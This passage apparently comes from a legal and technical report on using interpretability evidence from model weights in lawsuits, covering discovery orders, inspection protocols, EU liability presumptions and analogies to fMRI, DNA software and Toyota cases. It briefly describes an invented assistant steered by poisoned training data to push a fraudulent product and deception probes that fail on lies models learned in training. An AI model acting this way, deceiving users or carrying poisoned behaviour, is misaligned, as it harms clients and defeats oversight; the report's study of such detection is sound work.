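| Preservation | Hash and sign the weights and data | Take dated snapshots of logs, documents and settings | Save transcripts, times and the reported version |
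| Analysis | Probe activations, compare weights, trace behaviour to training data | Match logs, replay inputs on the parts within reach | Question the model or build a substitute for it |
| Likely report | A causal account that others can reproduce | A partial reconstruction with probabilities | Findings about behaviour, with low confidence |

In the medicines case, the developer has white-box access, the operator has grey-box access and the family has black-box access. In practice, access is often less neatly divided. An operator that has adapted an open model may hold all the weights, in which case the family doesn't need the original developer's cooperation. If the operator used the open model unchanged, the family's expert can download it and will then need only the hidden instruction, the settings and the full record of the conversation.

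Dehghantanha et al. illustrate the levels with an invented financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples, a finding they rate as high-confidence. The firm using the assistant can show that a suspicious entry in the document store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, a medium-confidence finding. The regulator can show that the assistant behaved harmfully, but not whether the model or its inputs caused this. It then learns that the provider has already updated the model.

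They describe their framework as preliminary and untested on a set of real investigations. Its high rating for white-box findings looks optimistic given the error rates in the previous section, and they warn that internal techniques give indications rather than automatic proof of a cause. The surest benefit of having the weights is that nobody can update the expert's copy between tests.

### What a US court can order

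Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other. Under Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the evidence must be relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. To assess proportionality, judges consider the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the evidence would help, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the likely benefit. Rule 34 lets a party inspect, copy, test or sample documents, data and objects that its opponent controls. Because the rule covers testing, the family's lawyers can argue that it lets them run the model as well as inspect its weights. If the family has sued only an operator that doesn't control the weights, its lawyers will need to subpoena the developer.

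Trade secrets are discoverable, but the judge can issue a protective order that limits who sees them and for what purpose. Anthropic's *Def's Reply ISO Mot. for Clarification of PO* (2025), a brief in a suit by music publishers, argues that companies disclose sensitive information about new technology because such orders confine its use to a single case. The same restriction on weights could stop the expert from publishing her results for other researchers to check. It could also stop the next family's expert from using a probe the first expert had trained, so every plaintiff would have to pay for the same work again.

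No published US order appears to have compelled or refused an opponent's access to the weights of a commercial language model. There appears to be none in Raine v. OpenAI or Garcia v. Character Technologies, two of the best-known chatbot injury cases, which parents brought after their teenage sons died. An unpublished order may exist, since many discovery rulings appear only on the court's docket and some are sealed. Courts have ruled on access to training data, source code and documents about models, and their reasoning suggests how they might treat weights.

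Plaintiffs have had the most success obtaining training data. In Tremblay v. OpenAI, a suit by authors, the court ordered OpenAI on 27 January 2025 to hand over a complete dataset used to train GPT-4, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). OpenAI had offered only documents of more than 20,000 words and objected that producing everything would put the data on a less secure system. In response, the court had the parties write a new security protocol under seal.

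In Kadrey v. Meta, another authors' suit, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Meta to produce the datasets it had used to train its Llama models not to violate intellectual property rights (*Public Version of Discovery Order at ECF No. 374*, 2025). The judge didn't require the authors to prove first that their books were in the datasets, because they couldn't prove it without access to them. He refused their request for the raw data from which Meta had made the datasets, which was far larger and "of dubious value". In Andersen v. Stability AI, a suit by artists, the same court denied a request for training data from sources other than LAION (*Order Denying Plaintiffs' Request for Non-LAION Training Datasets*, 2025). It sided with the image company Midjourney, which had argued that this data was irrelevant to the claims and too burdensome to produce.

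Source code has been harder to get. X Corp. and its AI company sued Apple and OpenAI over the exclusive integration of ChatGPT into the iPhone, and asked for OpenAI's source code to show that Apple could also have integrated their chatbot, Grok. The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas refused the request on 22 January 2026 in *X Corp. v. Apple Inc* (2026). The judge found the code irrelevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok. He added that even if the code were relevant, a party asking for such sensitive material must first try to get the information another way. OpenAI had already produced technical documents about how the integration worked. eDiscovery Today's *Source Code Discovery Denied, Hyperlinked Documents Discovery Granted* (2025) reports a similar result in Young v. Salesforce. In June 2025, a California magistrate judge in that case refused access to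 a chat product's source code but ordered disclosure of linked documents on its functions and architecture.

Two orders come closer to addressing weights. On 19 March 2025, in the Andersen case, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on ESI Protocol; Protective Order; Deposition Protocol* (2025) directed the parties to negotiate how to produce any "Model Data", given its size, structure and format. The court did not define the term or order anyone to produce such data. The artists wanted "source code" to mean human-readable instructions, which would have excluded weights because people cannot read them. The court chose a broader definition that includes formulas and specifications describing a program's algorithms in detail, because these can be as sensitive as the code. A developer might argue that weights fit this definition and deserve the same restrictions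 as source code.

In Disney v. Midjourney, the AI company wanted to see its opponents' models. According to the law professor Rebecca Tushnet's *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, an order of 15 June 2026 required the film studios to produce documents sufficient to show how they had developed or trained consumer image and video generators featuring the works in dispute, "including training datasets, datasources, or model weights". The order covers documents about the models but doesn't give Midjourney's experts a right to run them. The court considered systems not meant for consumers either irrelevant or too burdensome to include. Mealey's *Midjourney Urges 2nd Look At Movie Industry AI Use Discovery Ruling* (2026) reports that Midjourney asked the district judge to review the order, and Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright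 case* reports that the judge questioned the order's limits at a hearing.

The family has a better argument on relevance than X Corp. had, because their case is about what the model did. Proportionality also favours the family, because the developer has nearly all the evidence. But a judge who followed the reasoning in Texas would expect the family to start with the hidden instruction, the logs, the company's test results and ordinary questioning of the preserved model. They could then ask for the weights to settle a question that this evidence can't, such as whether the chatbot had identified the drug interaction. The developer might cite the published error rates to argue that examining the weights is of dubious value. Weak methods may therefore hurt the family's request for the weights, before anyone argues about admitting the testimony.

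### Reading rooms and experiments

Lawyers adapted their methods for inspecting AI data from software cases, in which an expert reads source code on an isolated computer. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, OpenAI introduced one of the first such protocols for training data on 24 September 2024, in Tremblay, and parties in other cases have borrowed it. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a magistrate judge adopted it, so the plaintiffs' side had to inspect the data in a secure room, on a computer cut off from the internet and other networks. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025) in Bartz v. Anthropic has much the same arrangement.

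The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re* (2024) sets the rules for inspecting OpenAI's training data in the New York Times case. OpenAI provides a secured laptop connected to a host computer that holds the data, with tools for viewing and searching it. The inspection room is open from 8:30 to 5:00 on business days, but with notice OpenAI must try to let automated searches run around the clock. Inspectors who want other software must supply it at least seven days ahead and get OpenAI's approval. They can't bring in phones or drives. Their notes may contain statistics, such as the number of matches, but no copied data. They can request printouts of "reasonable and limited portions" to take away, and OpenAI has seven business days to produce them or object.

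This suits somebody who is looking for a novel in a dataset, although even that can be slow. Sterne Kessler reports that the Tremblay plaintiffs abandoned a search for a single work because it would have taken more than six hours. The seven-day rule alone could severely hinder an expert running experiments. She might revise and rerun a script 20 times in a day as she follows up odd results. If OpenAI treated each version as new software, those 20 runs could take 20 weeks.

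A laptop for viewing files also can't run a large model. The host computer would need enough chips to run the model many times, since the random-weight controls alone could require running 100 copies.

The expert would produce far more data than she could print. Stored at two bytes per number, the layer outputs of Llama-3.1-8B for 1,000 conversations of 10,000 tokens would fill about 2.6 terabytes. Under the protocol, she could probably write down that a probe caught 80 of 100 cases, but another expert would need the activations or the weights to check that result. The parties would also have to decide whether she may take the probe itself, a list of a few thousand numbers derived from the developer's secrets, out of the room.

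There are signs that protocols can adapt. In a case against the music generator Udio, according to Sterne Kessler, the company let the record labels analyse its training audio with Audible Magic, a program that identifies recordings. The New York protocol also lets either side ask the court to amend it for good cause. But it will be harder to persuade a judge to allow weights off-site than training data, because anyone who steals a copy can run the developer's product without paying for it and without its safeguards.

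### Who should run the tests?

If the weights stay with the developer, the expert could use them remotely by sending her code to the developer's server and receiving the results. The court would have to decide how much computing power she gets, how long approval of her code can take and which results she can take away. It would also have to keep the developer's lawyers from reading the server's record of her runs.

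That record would reveal the tests that failed, which a court may let a party withhold. In Disney v. Midjourney, the magistrate judge let the studios keep secret the prompts they had tried on Midjourney but left out of their complaint, as part of their lawyers' preparation. If courts treat interpretability tests the same way, a party could have a private consultant test every layer and pass only the best one to the expert who testifies. Tushnet objects that the ruling makes it harder to find out how much effort it takes to get an infringing image. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Richlin mostly denies Midjourney's motion to compel discovery* (2026) points out that the magistrate judge in the music publishers' case against Anthropic found figures on such effort relevant. A protocol for weights should settle in advance whether each side must disclose all its runs.

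The developer could also run the tests itself, following the family's design. A protocol in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft* uses this approach for logs, with OpenAI drawing two samples of conversations, each five million rows, and running keyword searches on them. The weights would never leave the developer's control, and its engineers already know how to run the model. But the expert couldn't follow up a surprising result without negotiating again, and she would have to trust her opponent's work. She could submit the same conversation several times under different names and check that the results match, which would catch careless errors but wouldn't catch a developer determined to cheat.

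In a motion for sanctions filed on 9 July, the News Plaintiffs (2026), a group that includes the New York Times, claim that OpenAI told the court it couldn't efficiently search its training data or logs for their articles, though it had already done so. They say this came out only when the court ordered a company witness to testify a second time, after at least 14 motions and 11 hearings. They also complain that the inspection room was in San Francisco, where neither of the law firms for the Times and the Daily News had an office. These are one side's claims, and much of the supporting testimony is blacked out in the public version.

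A third possibility is for the judge to appoint a neutral expert, which Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows in federal court. Both sides can question the expert, and in most civil cases they share the cost as the judge directs. The developer would have to trust only one outsider with the weights. But many leading interpretability researchers work for or have worked with AI companies, so it may be hard to find someone both sides accept. A neutral expert could also choose the wrong method, and jurors may trust a witness more because the judge appointed them.

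The best arrangement for the medicines case is probably for a neutral technician to run the tests designed by both experts on a preserved copy of the weights. Each expert could then see the results, ask for a limited number of further tests and argue about what the results mean. The technician would need to know how to run models but wouldn't have to judge which interpretability method is best.

### When the evidence no longer exists

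If the developer has deleted the weights or the context, the family can ask for a remedy under Rule 37(e). The rule applies when a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic data it should have kept for a lawsuit, and nobody can restore or replace the data. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the data was unfavourable only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of it. A developer that retired the model on schedule before anyone complained will probably face no penalty. Rule 37(b) covers violations of court orders and doesn't require the same finding of intent, which is another reason to ask for a preservation order early.

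The News Plaintiffs ask the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million logs, to find that the full logs show, or would have shown, substantial and systematic reproduction of their articles, and to tell jurors about these findings. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the magistrate judge put off an earlier request for sanctions but ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. These logs predate OpenAI's filter for blocking such reproduction, so they may better show what the model itself tended to write.

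Jurors can easily imagine that deleted logs contained copied articles, but it is harder to say what missing weights would have shown. If the developer has deleted the weights, the family has lost the chance to examine them, though an examination might have missed the truth even if the family's claim was right. A court could more safely presume the result of a simple test, such as that the chatbot would have given a warning without the operator's instruction, than presume that the model "knew" about the danger.

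### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

Courts in most EU countries don't give claimants anything like US discovery. Directive 2024/2853, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, narrows this gap. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, though a later update that substantially changes the software may count as a new product.

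Under Article 9 of the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable way, and a copy of the weights alone doesn't meet that requirement. The directive doesn't say whether a claimant's expert may run experiments on a model, so national courts will have to decide.

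The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Article 10 provides several presumptions. If the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective. Unlike the presumption under Rule 37(e), this one doesn't require proof of bad intent. The court also presumes a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulties in proving them despite the disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity. One example in the recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, is a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. According to the recitals, the claimant need not explain the system's characteristics to establish this difficulty.

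In the medicines case, the chatbot's answers to repeated questions, together with the operator's hidden instruction, might be enough to show that a defect is likely, without any examination of activations. The developer could object that the family is complaining about information, which is not a product according to the recitals. The family would answer that the defect is in the software that produced the information. Courts have not yet settled the point.

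The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. A developer that wants to show that its model did not cause the harm has the weights, the logs and the staff to examine them, so in a European court the defendant may well be the first party to call an interpretability expert. The family would then need access to the same weights to check the expert's work.

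## How have courts treated comparable expert evidence?

A judge asked to admit interpretability testimony will look for earlier rulings on similar evidence. A ruling on probes, features or circuits would be the best guide, but one could be hard to find because US trial judges often rule on expert testimony in spoken or unpublished orders. Courts have dealt at length with brain scans, DNA software, engine-control code and the contents of model weights, and each resembles interpretability analysis in some respects.

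### A brain scan as a lie detector

Lorne Semrau, a psychologist, ran two companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes. Federal prosecutors accused him of billing public health programmes for more expensive services than his doctors had provided. He said he had not meant to defraud anyone, and offered the results of a brain scan to show that he was telling the truth.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) indicates which parts of the brain are working harder by tracking changes in blood oxygen. Steven Laken, whose company sold the lie-detection test, had run studies in which volunteers "stole" a ring or a watch and then answered questions about it in a scanner. His team looked for regions that were more active when the volunteers lied. Researchers train a deception probe in much the same way, on answers they told the model to falsify.

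Stranch (2012) wrote the opinion in *United States v. Lorne Semrau* for the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Laken had reported accuracy rates of 86% to 97%, but conceded that one of his studies had reached only 71%. All his studies used mock scenarios, and he knew of no research on people accused of real crimes. The volunteers were 18 to 50 years old, while Semrau was 63. Nobody had studied how the brain responds when someone facing prison answers questions about events from years earlier.

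In *United States v. Semrau*, the trial court excluded fMRI lie-detection evidence offered by the defendant, and the Sixth Circuit upheld that decision. The main problem under Rule 702 was that the method had no known error rate outside the laboratory. Judge Stranch also doubted that anyone could measure that rate, because only Semrau knew whether he was lying.

Deception probes have the same weakness, since the one that Cooney and colleagues rebuilt did barely better than guessing on lies that models had learned in training. A lawyer seeking to exclude a probe could cite both *Semrau* and this result.

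Laken scanned Semrau three times. The first scan, about the billing codes, indicated that he was truthful. The second, about bills for a different kind of test, indicated deception. Laken blamed fatigue, shortened the questions and repeated the second scan, which Semrau passed. The magistrate judge asked whether a fourth scan would have shown deception again. If a liar has a 30% chance of passing any one scan, and the examiner allows three attempts and keeps the first pass, the liar's chance rises to about 66% (1 − 0.7³). An interpretability expert who tries several layers and reports the one that supports her client creates the same problem.

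Laken also said that a "deceptive" result was accurate only 6% of the time for a person who claimed to be truthful. In one study, the test had recognised only 6% of truthful people as truthful and flagged the other 94% as deceptive. Peter Imrey, a statistician who testified for the government, pointed out that this does not give a flagged person a 6% chance of being a liar. If the test also flagged every liar, a flag would be only 1.06 times as likely for a liar as for a truthful person (1/0.94). It would raise a 50% probability of lying to about 52%, so the flag was almost worthless as evidence of deception and was not evidence of honesty.

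The court also excluded the scans under Rule 403, which covers evidence whose risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. Semrau's lawyer had arranged the scans without telling the prosecution, so Semrau risked nothing by taking them. The results could describe his answers only as a whole, and Laken admitted that he could not tell whether Semrau had answered any particular question truthfully (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee, 2010).

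Evidence from a model's activations would avoid some of these problems. A probe can score one particular answer. An expert can also recover the activations from which the model computed that answer, whereas Laken could only test what Semrau believed during the scan, years after the billing. The other side can repeat every test on an identical copy of the weights, and fatigue cannot affect the results.

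The concern about credibility also applies less to a chatbot. In 2010 a New York judge excluded Laken's testimony about a key witness in another case because it was up to the jury to decide whether to believe the witness. In the medicines case, the chatbot's answer is the conduct in dispute, not witness testimony. Jurors could still give a machine's analysis of another machine more weight than it deserves.

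*Semrau* does not permanently bar fMRI evidence. The Sixth Circuit asked only whether the trial judge had abused his discretion, so it might also have upheld a decision to admit better evidence. Day on Torts' *Use of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, a lawyer's blog post, quotes the court as saying that a trial judge may one day find such a technology reliable enough. Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012) called the result right, at least given what researchers knew at the time.

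A Maryland judge had reached the same result a month earlier in a murder case. The MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection* reports that he applied the Frye standard, which some states use instead of Daubert. Frye requires that the relevant scientists generally accept the method, and he found that they did not accept fMRI for detecting lies.

### Two kinds of validity

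Courts have been much more welcoming to DNA evidence, but that took time. According to PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), people at first hailed DNA analysis as infallible, even though laboratories had no consistent rules for declaring a match. After a New York court excluded DNA evidence in 1989, scientists worked together on reliable procedures. Analysis of DNA from a single person later became the "gold standard" of forensic science.

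Courts admitted microscopic hair comparison without such a correction. In 2002 the FBI used DNA to recheck hairs that its examiners had matched, and found that 11% came from different people. A later review found scientifically invalid testimony in more than 95% of the cases where an FBI hair examiner helped incriminate a defendant at trial. Excluding interpretability evidence for now might therefore help the field, if researchers respond as the DNA scientists did.

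PCAST distinguished two kinds of validity and connected each to a part of Rule 702. A method has foundational validity if several groups have tested it under conditions suited to its intended use, shown that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, and measured how accurate it is. This matches the rule's requirement of "reliable principles and methods". Validity as applied means that the expert used the method reliably in the case at hand, which the rule also requires. The expert must have shown in tests that she can get the right answer, and she must let other scientists review her notes and claim no more accuracy than the studies found.

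In the medicines case, foundational validity would require studies showing how often the method correctly identifies what influenced a model's answer. For validity as applied, the expert would have to show that the studies tested the method on material similar to long conversations about medicines, and that she followed the same procedure. A probe that worked on short trivia questions might have foundational validity for trivia but lack validity as applied to this case.

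PCAST also distinguished objective methods, which follow a fixed procedure with little human judgement, from subjective ones. Researchers can validate an objective method by checking each step, but a subjective method only as a whole, with error-rate studies like those for fingerprint examiners. A finished probe with a fixed threshold is fairly objective, while circuit analysis is more subjective because the researcher groups features, names them and decides which to test. By PCAST's reasoning, a court should want to know how often different analysts reach the right circuit, and an expert's long experience can't replace that figure.

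PCAST applied these ideas to samples containing DNA from several people. Examiners had interpreted such mixtures by judgement, which PCAST found unreliable. Newer programs, called probabilistic genotyping software, calculate how much more likely the DNA data would be if the suspect had contributed than if an unrelated person had. PCAST considered them a major improvement, but wanted evidence that the mathematical method was valid and that the programs carried it out correctly.

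In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) found enough evidence of validity for some programs that analyze DNA mixtures, but only for mixtures of up to three people where the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the intact DNA. In a later addendum, PCAST repeated that studies had tested validity only within a limited range of samples. A court could limit interpretability testimony in the same way, for example to short texts and models of the type that researchers had tested.

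Forensic scientists have contested PCAST's approach. The D.C. Department of Forensic Sciences' *SAB Statement in Response to PCAST Report* cites published reviews in which critics accuse PCAST of misapplying statistics and ignoring existing data. Judges don't have to follow PCAST, since it expressly left admissibility decisions to the courts. An expert on model internals could still expect the other side to ask about both kinds of validity.

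### Access to DNA source code

The dispute over DNA software also concerned who could examine it. In 2017, police in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding another. They arrested Corey Pickett and found a revolver and a ski mask along the route he had taken. Some of the DNA samples were unsuitable for traditional analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, a private company. Its program, TrueAllele, identified Pickett as a source of DNA on the revolver and the mask.

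In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), decided by the New Jersey Appellate Division, the defence had asked for the source code of Cybergenetics' program. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of the company and the prosecution's expert, said the code ran to about 170,000 lines and would take one person eight and a half years to read. The company offered a supervised inspection, with handwritten notes only and an automatic fine of $1,000,000 for a breach. The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, replied that he also needed to run the code.

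The trial judge refused the defence's request, but the appeals court reversed the decision. It held that a defendant who shows a particular need for the code of novel genotyping software can get it, along with related documents such as bug reports, under a protective order. The trial judge should consider:

1. whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from an expert
2. how specific the request is
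3. how to protect the company's intellectual property
4. anything else particular to the case.

The court relied heavily on the history of another program, FST, which New York City had used in thousands of prosecutions. FST had passed validation studies, but when a federal judge ordered the release of its code, reviewers found that it left some data out of its calculation without any notice to the user. The omission tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt, according to two software experts who filed a brief in *Pickett*. The city's laboratory then phased FST out.

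The court also cited errors in STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor. This example was weaker because the court accepted that testing, not code review, had first revealed those errors. In a published response, STRmix (2021) disputed some of what outside groups had told the court about its software.

Of the 36 validation studies Cybergenetics could cite, only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin had written six of those and advised on the seventh. None of the 36 tested whether the source code correctly implemented the method.

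Eighteen courts had nevertheless refused access to the code. The first court to rule on the evidence, in Pennsylvania in 2012, relied on two studies by Perlin, and later courts relied on its reasoning. The New Jersey judges called this chain of rulings a "house of cards". The same problem could arise with interpretability evidence if one judge admits a probe based on its developer's own papers and other judges follow that ruling.

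*Pickett* would help the family most if the developer's expert relied on a tool that only the developer had. Suppose he traces the chatbot's answer with a transcoder that his company trained and nobody outside the company has tested. The family can argue that they need the transcoder, the code that built the graph and the records of failed runs to question him properly. They can also cite Adams if a protocol lets their expert look at files but not run them. Access to run the software matters even more for a model than for a DNA program, because a person can read source code line by line but can't read weights that way.

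The comparison is weaker in other respects. Pickett faced prison, and the court based its decision partly on his constitutional right to a fair trial. The family in a civil suit has no equivalent right, and is asking for the product it is suing over, whereas Pickett asked for the instrument that produced the evidence against him. A federal judge is not bound by a New Jersey ruling and might prefer the reasoning in *X Corp. v. Apple*, where the Texas court refused access to OpenAI's source code.

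Access to source code doesn't settle admissibility either. In another New Jersey murder case, Paul Caneiro's lawyers argued that their limited code review could not replace independent checks of the software. In March 2025, Judge Lemieux (2025) denied the motion to exclude evidence from two versions of STRmix. NBC News' *N.J. judge allows use of powerful DNA tool in quadruple murder trial* reports that he found in a 212-page ruling that the program had withstood repeated testing.

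Prosecutors in New York argued that the number of laboratories and courts that had accepted STRmix proved its general acceptance, according to a 2025 decision from the New York State Courts. An interpretability expert could not yet make that argument about forensic use. She could show that many researchers use probes, but they mostly use them to study models, not to determine what happened in one conversation.

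### A possible fault in Toyota's engine software

In 2007 Jean Bookout's Toyota Camry sped up as she left a highway in Oklahoma. She could not stop it, and the crash injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. In *Bookout v. Toyota*, the plaintiffs blamed the software that controlled the throttle, the valve that sets how much air reaches the engine. NASA engineers had examined Toyota's system for the government and reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic fault that explained such accidents.

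Michael Barr, the plaintiffs' expert on software built into machines, studied the source code in a secure room. He testified that an error in the computer's memory could stop one of the software's tasks. This task did several jobs, including controlling the throttle and running some of the safety checks that should have caught the failure. In tests on a car, the plaintiffs' experts deliberately stopped the task and showed that the car could keep its speed or accelerate without the driver's foot on the pedal.

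Barr could not show that the task had stopped in Bookout's car, because the software kept no record of such a failure and restarting the car would have cleared it. The plaintiffs combined his account of what could go wrong with evidence from the crash, including long skid marks that suggested she had tried to brake. In October 2013 the jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million in compensation. The parties settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

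A federal judge in California took a similar view that month in another Toyota case. He let the claim go to a jury even though nobody had identified the exact software error. He reasoned that the jury could infer a defect from the other evidence. The Oklahoma verdict is not binding precedent, since a jury doesn't explain its reasoning and no appeals court reviewed the case.

The plaintiffs' experts showed what the car could do by stopping the task, just as an expert who steers a model by strengthening a "false reassurance" direction shows what a chatbot can do, but neither test shows what happened in the incident in dispute. *Bookout* suggests that a jury may accept this limitation if the expert describes a specific failure and other evidence makes it plausible. In the medicines case, that other evidence could include the operator's instruction, similar complaints from other users and the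 results of rerunning the conversation.

But Barr had a better excuse for the gap, because the crash had left no record of the memory. An expert with the weights and the full text can recompute the activations from the actual conversation. If she testifies only about what the model could have done, the other side will ask why she didn't check what it did. *Bookout* is more useful to her if the developer has deleted the hidden context or the exact version of the model, because she is then in much the same position as Barr.

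Engine software is also easier to criticise than a model's weights. Engineers write it for known purposes, and an expert can check each line against the car industry's coding rules. Barr could tell the jury that Toyota had broken many of them. There are no comparable rules for how a language model should arrange its features, so an expert who finds a strange circuit has to connect it to harmful behaviour before she can call it a defect.

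### What model weights contain

Two European courts ruled on the contents of model weights in copyright cases within a week of each other in November 2025. They reached opposite results, largely because the parties had proved different things about different models.

In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it could not prove that the training had taken place in the UK. It continued to claim that the model's weights, which Stability had brought into the country, were an "infringing copy" of its photographs. English law defines "infringing copy" by statute.

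On 4 November, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible object such as a set of weights could in principle be an infringing copy, but she rejected Getty's claim because the weights did not store or reproduce the photographs and never had. She relied on the technical evidence about how training gradually adjusts the weights to capture patterns in images. Getty argued that the weights were infringing because making them had involved copying, not that they stored its photographs. The judge therefore did not have to resolve a dispute between experts about whether a particular photograph could be recovered from the weights.

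The music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court held that the weights of OpenAI's models contained reproductions of the lyrics. OpenAI had argued that its models learn patterns from all their training data and don't store particular texts. The court considered it enough that the lyrics were fixed in the weights in a form the models could reproduce, even if only as probabilities.

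GEMA proved this without examining the models' internals. Neither side disputed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. GEMA entered simple prompts asking for the lyrics, and the chatbot returned text that largely matched them. The court reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

A rough calculation shows why this reasoning is strong. Suppose a model that had not been trained on a song could guess each token of it correctly 20% of the time, given the preceding tokens. Its chance of writing a 40-token verse without a mistake would be 0.2⁴⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁸. Coincidence would be much more likely with short or common phrases. An expert would also have to rule out other sources of the lyrics, such as a web search.

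The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different systems, Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's language models. A model may also memorise a popular song but not one of millions of photographs. *Getty* is therefore not evidence that weights can never contain a copy, nor is *GEMA* evidence that they contain everything in the training data. Getty obtained permission to appeal, and OpenAI could also appeal in Germany.

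Neither court based its finding on probes, features or circuits. An expert in the Munich case could have tried to find the components that stored a song's lyrics, then disabled them to see whether the model could still reproduce other songs but not that one. That could have strengthened the evidence that the model stored the lyrics, but the court did not need to know where in the weights they were.

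The family in the medicines case can use the same kind of proof to establish that the chatbot's weights hold the correct warning, by asking the stored model neutral questions with web search switched off. The family's task is harder, however, because GEMA had to prove only that the lyrics were in the weights, while the family also wants to prove that the model used the warning information while writing "safe".

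## Would testimony from model internals meet the standards for expert evidence?

Neither copyright judge had to decide whether to hear an expert on probes or circuits. A judge who must decide this will start with the ordinary rules on expert evidence. A hiring case is a good example for testing these rules, because Karvonen and Marks have already shown what kind of experiment an expert could run.

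Suppose a woman sues an employer whose language model recommended against interviewing her. Her expert has the weights, the employer's full prompt and 400 applications for the same job. The expert prepares two versions of each application that differ only in the applicant's sex. She then removes the direction for sex from the model's activations. The recommendation changes on 48 of the 400 women's versions (12%), in 44 cases from rejection to interview. When she makes changes of the same size in random directions, the recommendation changes on only 8 on average (2%). These figures are invented, and the models in the actual study tended to favour women.

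The expert would like to tell the jury three things:

1. Removing the direction for sex changed the recommendation on 12% of the women's applications.
2. The model rejected the plaintiff by these steps: it inferred from her women's college that she was a woman, predicted that she would take long periods of leave, and marked her down as unreliable.
3. The model intended to exclude women.

### What Rule 702 requires

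Fox Rothschild's *Expert's Own Admissions Limit His Trial Testimony In DNJ Patent Case* (2026) quotes the current rule. The witness must have the right knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The side that calls her must also show that it is more likely than not that:

- (a) her specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact
- (b) her testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
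- (c) it is the product of reliable principles and methods
- (d) her opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

An amendment in December 2023 added the words "more likely than not." Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had treated these requirements as questions of weight for the jury, when the judge should have decided them. The amendment also changed (d), which used to require that the expert had applied her methods reliably and now requires that her opinion reflect a reliable application of them. An expert can run a sound experiment and still fail (d) by claiming more than it showed.

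For (c), judges usually turn to the Daubert guidelines, which cover testing, peer review, error rates, general acceptance, and whether any standards control how experts use the method.

In General Electric v. Joiner (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. The plaintiff, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed chemicals called PCBs, and his experts relied partly on studies in which researchers had injected infant mice with massive doses. An expert who relies on tests of small models and short prompts can expect the same objection.

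In Kumho Tire v. Carmichael (1999), an expert blamed a blowout on a defect because, by his own rule of thumb, the tyre did not show enough signs of misuse. The Court upheld the exclusion of his testimony. It said that judges must screen every kind of expert testimony, that the Daubert factors are flexible, and that an expert must be as rigorous in court as specialists are in their ordinary work.

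New York, Illinois, Pennsylvania and some other states still use the general-acceptance test from Frye v. United States (1923), a case about an early lie detector based on blood pressure. Under this test, a court can exclude a novel technique despite excellent test results and admit an accepted one that has no measured error rate.

The table applies the Daubert factors to the three opinions.

| Factor | 12% of recommendations changed | The steps | Intention |
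|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Both sides can repeat the experiment on the same weights | Both sides can test single steps, but nobody knows the true sequence | No agreed test exists |
| Peer review | Published studies use similar edits | The methods are published, but reviewed studies have reached conflicting explanations | Researchers disagree about what the word would mean |
| Error rate | The sampling error is known, but not how often such directions capture something else | Unknown for commercial models | None |
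| Standards | The expert chooses the layers, the data and the size of the edit | The expert also groups, labels and prunes features | None |
| General acceptance | Common in research, rare in investigations of real decisions | Common in research, with serious published reservations | None |

### Removing the direction for sex

The plaintiff's lawyer would say that jurors can't tell from a pile of applications whether the model used the applicants' sex. Swapping names doesn't fully answer that, because a women's college or a sorority also reveals sex. The edit can remove many such hints at once. The expert used the employer's own model, prompt and applicants, which helps with (b) and (d). She can also easily state her sampling error. With 400 applications, the true share for similar applications is probably between 9% and 15%.

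The employer would reply that the experiment shows how an edited model behaves, not why the original model rejected this applicant. Under Daubert, expert evidence has to fit the question in dispute. The Supreme Court's example was the phases of the moon, which can help show whether a night was dark, but not whether somebody behaved irrationally because the moon was full.

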